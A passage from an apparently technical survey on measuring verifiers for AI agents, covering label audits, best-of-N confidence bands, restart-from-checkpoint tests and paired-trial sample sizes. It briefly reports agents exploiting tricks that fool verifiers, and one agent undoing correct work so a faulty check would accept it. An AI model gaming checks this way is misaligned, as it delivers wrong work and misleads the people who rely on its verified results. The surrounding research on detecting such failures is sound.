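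Sun, Yu and colleagues also checked some of the labels. On OSWorld's desktop tasks, their verifier had 28 apparent false positives, but in about 18 of them the official evaluator had wrongly failed the run. Correcting those labels would reduce the false positive rate from 14% to roughly 5%. However, checking only the cases where the verifier and the label disagree can never lower the verifier's score, because it misses every case where both are wrong. A fair audit would also include a random sample of cases where they agree. This verifier only judged finished runs, so its results don't show what would happen if an agent acted on its verdicts.

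### Relabelling the agent's current work

Once an agent is in use, its runs are the most relevant test cases, and the only extra expense is labelling them. The evaluator should sample accepted and rejected work separately. Suppose the verifier accepts 600 of 1,000 patches. Experts label 100 of the accepted patches and find 8 wrong, then label 50 of the rejected ones and find 5 correct. Across all 1,000 patches, that implies the verifier accepted about 48 wrong ones and rejected about 40 correct ones. Its true positive rate is about 93%, its false positive rate about 12% and its precision 92%.

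Finding rare exploits takes larger samples. If 1% of accepted patches use a trick that fools the verifier, a random sample of 100 will miss it 37% of the time, while a sample of 300 will miss it 5% of the time. Labelling the top-rated work, as Lin and colleagues did in LM2LM, finds such problems sooner, but the error rates in that sample don't represent all the work. A team that wants to find exploits early and also estimate the overall error rates needs a sample of top-rated work and a separate random sample.

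These labels are hard to replace during training. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the data a training system normally has, such as attempts and rewards, are generally not enough to detect the errors a verifier accepts. They have a trusted source audit some of the answers and use the results to correct the reward. In their experiments, auditing only part of the output reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers.

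Rechecking rejections is easier to automate. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a small language model rechecks answers that a rule-based verifier rejected, which gives a running estimate of the false negative rate. This improved training in the paper's experiments. But a system that rechecks only rejections can't find wrong answers that the verifier accepted.

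### Certifying a best-of-N curve

For best-of-N, a team can measure the result directly, because the verifier's choice doesn't change the attempts. The team usually plots accuracy against the number of attempts and picks a point on the curve. Since it picks after looking at every point, a margin of error calculated for a single point is too narrow. The team needs a band that contains the whole curve with, say, 95% confidence.

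*Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) gives a method for computing such a band from fewer attempts. The test used 100 multiple-choice questions, with up to 64 answers each, and a margin of about three points either way. The method needed 79,133 answers and only 6,160 correctness labels, while a standard design needs 192,000 answers.

The test needs few labels because the chosen answer changes only when a new answer scores higher than all earlier ones. If scores don't tie, the tenth answer does this with probability 1/10 and the sixty-fourth with probability 1/64. On average, therefore, fewer than five of 64 answers set a new high score, and only those need labels.

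The method needs fewer answers because it returns to the same questions. With 64 answers to choose from, differences between questions typically account for about three-quarters of the variation in whether the chosen answer is right. Drawing questions at random adds that variation as noise. The method instead visits every question in each round and generates two fresh series of answers per question. How often the two series disagree shows how much noise remains within questions.

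The narrow band applies only to those 100 questions. Sarkar and Baichoo give a simple way to extend it to new questions from the same source, but with 100 questions this would add about 20 points to the margin. Reducing that addition to five points would take nearly 1,600 questions.

The results show how little a weak verifier can add. With each answer's average log-probability as the score, accuracy rose from 73.6% with one answer to 76.7% with 64, while coverage rose to 96.0%.

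The method needs fewer labels but still requires many attempts. The 79,133 short answers cost $1.91 to generate, whereas the same number of agent runs at $1 each would cost $79,133. Sarkar and Baichoo extend their bands to attempts that depend on earlier ones, as in a revision loop, but this doesn't reduce the number of runs needed. The extension also requires that the agent stay fixed and that the complete sequences be independent.

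### Following a verdict to its consequences

Restarting an agent from saved work uses fewer resources than running every task from the beginning, and it shows the effects of a wrong verdict. *AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this approach with programs that a language model writes to check recurring office tasks. Such a program can fail when the starting data change. In one task, the agent had to leave a garden plot's status unchanged. The status was "Active" when the model wrote one of the programs, so that program always required "Active". When the plot started as "Dormant", the program rejected the correct result and accepted a wrong one.

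The researchers first changed the starting data and tested each program on three or four finished states with known labels. They then took 44 agent runs on tasks with the changed data and saved each run at two points, early and at the end. The agent resumed from each of the 88 saved points, with a program deciding whether to accept its work. If the program accepted the work, the system delivered it. Otherwise, the system told the agent only that the check had not accepted the outcome, and allowed up to two more rounds before withholding the work.

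In 33 of the 44 runs, the assigned program had made no mistakes on the labelled states, and the system delivered correct work from both saved points in 32 of them. In the other 11, the program had made at least one mistake, and the system delivered correct work from both points in only one. A small static test therefore predicted the outcomes very well when its starting data matched the data in use. A program that passed the same test on the original data could still fail in these runs. The analysis was exploratory, and a team would need labelled states from its own tasks to repeat it.

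The gatekeeper nevertheless did worse than simply asking the agent to keep checking its work and then delivering the result. This alternative delivered correct work from 84 of the 88 points, compared with 66 for the gatekeeper. Of the 17 results that the gatekeeper withheld, 13 were correct. Delivering the work after the last round anyway would have raised the gatekeeper's total to 79, and no accuracy score would show this effect of the withholding rule.

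Some wrong rejections also led the agent to break its own work. In one case, the agent had assigned issues to the right team, but the program still had an old team stored. After the rejection, the agent moved two issues to the old team, and the program accepted the change.

### A paired trial

The most direct test is to run the agent on the same tasks with and without the verifier. It has six steps:

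1. Choose tasks that played no part in building or tuning the verifier, and use the current agent. Fix the threshold, the feedback, the limits on time and tokens, and the main measure of success before starting.
2. Run every task without the verifier and again with it, from the same starting state. If the budget allows, repeat both several times.
3. Grade all the results with something independent of the verifier, and hide from the grader which runs used it.
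4. Count the tasks the verifier rescued and the tasks it ruined. The net change is the difference divided by the number of tasks, and the two counts also give the recovery and disruption rates.
5. Give a plain agent the same total computing as the agent with the verifier, for example by asking it to keep checking its work.
6. Run another version in which the interventions are as frequent as the verifier's but come at random times. For feedback on finished work, send the agent a verdict from a different run.

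The comparison in step 5 shows whether money is better spent on the verifier than on letting the agent work longer. The comparison in step 6 shows whether the verdicts carry useful information. The critic in the study by Vasudev and colleagues did only two points better than random timing.

### How many tasks a trial needs

Tasks with the same outcome in both versions say nothing about which is better, so the precision depends on how many outcomes change. Let *q* be the share of tasks whose outcome changes in either direction, and Δ the net change. To have an 80% chance of detecting Δ at the usual 5% significance level, the trial needs about

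*n* = (1.96√*q* + 0.84√(*q* − Δ²))² / Δ²

tasks. If one task in five changes outcome, 50 tasks are enough only for a net change of about 17 points. About ten outcomes would change, and roughly nine of them would have to go the same way. Detecting a net change of 5 points takes about 625 tasks. Here are the approximate numbers for other cases:

| Tasks whose outcome changes | To detect 10 points | To detect 5 points | To detect 3 points |
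|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76 | 312 | 870 |
| 20% | 155 | 625 | 1,742 |
| 40% | 312 | 1,254 | 3,486 |

Most published trials are too small to detect modest effects. In the 100 HotPotQA runs by Vasudev and colleagues, the critic rescued 7 tasks and ruined 11. A trial of that size can reliably detect only net changes of about 12 percentage points or more, so the net loss of 4 is no evidence that the critic did harm. The fall of more than 25 points for MiniMax was large enough to detect. The agentic verifier that rescued 16 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks and ruined 6 had a net gain of 11 points, below the 15 that its trial could reliably detect. In the experiments by Ning and colleagues, each comparison between the gatekeeper and the simple alternative used only 22 saved points, and the 95% intervals were 27 to 36 percentage points wide.

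Small trials also exaggerate the effects they detect. Suppose a verifier's true gain is 5 points and the verifier changes the outcome of one task in five. With 50 tasks, a measured gain would have to be at least about 12 points to be statistically significant, which is more than twice the true gain.

Many outcomes change by chance from run to run, so repeating runs can improve precision with less work than finding more tasks. Two runs of Qwen-3-8B without a critic had different outcomes on 22% of HotPotQA questions. If chance causes all the changes, four runs per task in each version give about the same precision as one run on four times as many tasks. Repeated runs help less if the verifier really helps on some tasks and hurts on others, because the choice of tasks then matters more.

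When a verifier supplies the training reward, each trained agent is a single result, so the number of test tasks isn't the main limit. Testing two agents, each trained with a different reward, on 10,000 tasks would measure them precisely but wouldn't show which reward usually trains better agents.

### The case for static tests

Venkatkrishna and colleagues argue that the improvement in a policy trained with a verifier is a noisy and poor measure of the verifier's reward quality. That improvement also depends on what the model already knew and on the training method, and some models improve even with random rewards. Full training runs are also too expensive to repeat for every change to a verifier.

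This is a good reason to use static tests when developing a verifier. An experiment that needs 625 tasks to detect a five-point gain is too large to repeat for 20 designs. A disappointing trial also wouldn't show what went wrong, whereas checks on labelled states can trace a wrong rejection to a team name the verifier remembered.

But a team deciding whether to use a verifier wants to know how it works with a particular agent and training method, so the other influences are part of what the team needs to measure. Venkatkrishna and colleagues themselves describe accuracy on pairs as only weakly predictive of results in use. They used harder lists and full rankings instead, and still checked their conclusions in a best-of-N test.

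Many verifiers are never tested in use. Zhang and colleagues built their verifier generator with self-improving systems in mind, but left testing inside such a system to future work, so we don't yet know whether the verifiers' higher agreement with official labels would lead to better agents.

### A protocol for each use

Testing a verifier that chooses among finished attempts doesn't require a live trial. Developers can collect several attempts per task from the current agent and label them all. They can then check how well the verifier ranks attempts at the same task, and replay the selection with the number of attempts they plan to use. The verifier's choices can be compared with a random attempt, a majority vote where possible, and coverage. Developers can use half the tasks to set the threshold and the number of attempts, as Iyengar's planner does, and measure success on the other half.

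Before letting a critic interrupt an agent, developers can run it silently and record when it would have interrupted. They can then count the successful runs with at least one false alarm, checking the first few steps separately. If most successful runs have one, testing can end there. Otherwise, the next step is a paired trial on tasks of the difficulty expected in use, with random interruptions as a control. Starting with about 50 tasks can reveal a collapse in performance, but the lack of one isn't evidence that the critic helps.

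A good test of a verifier that can send work back starts from saved results that include plenty of correct ones. It compares the verifier's feedback with a neutral request to keep checking, over the same number of rounds, and measures how often the agent breaks correct work and how often the system withholds it. The test also covers different rules for what happens after the final rejection, since changing that rule may help more than improving the verifier.

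To test a verifier that will be used for training, developers can first check whether it can rank the current policy's attempts at the same task. They can then use it to train several agents with different seeds, and compare these with agents trained on random rewards and, if possible, on true labels. At each stage, they can label a random sample of new attempts and a sample of the highest-scoring ones, using a checker that played no part in the reward to measure success. If the reward keeps rising while true success falls, they can stop training and go back to an earlier version of the agent.
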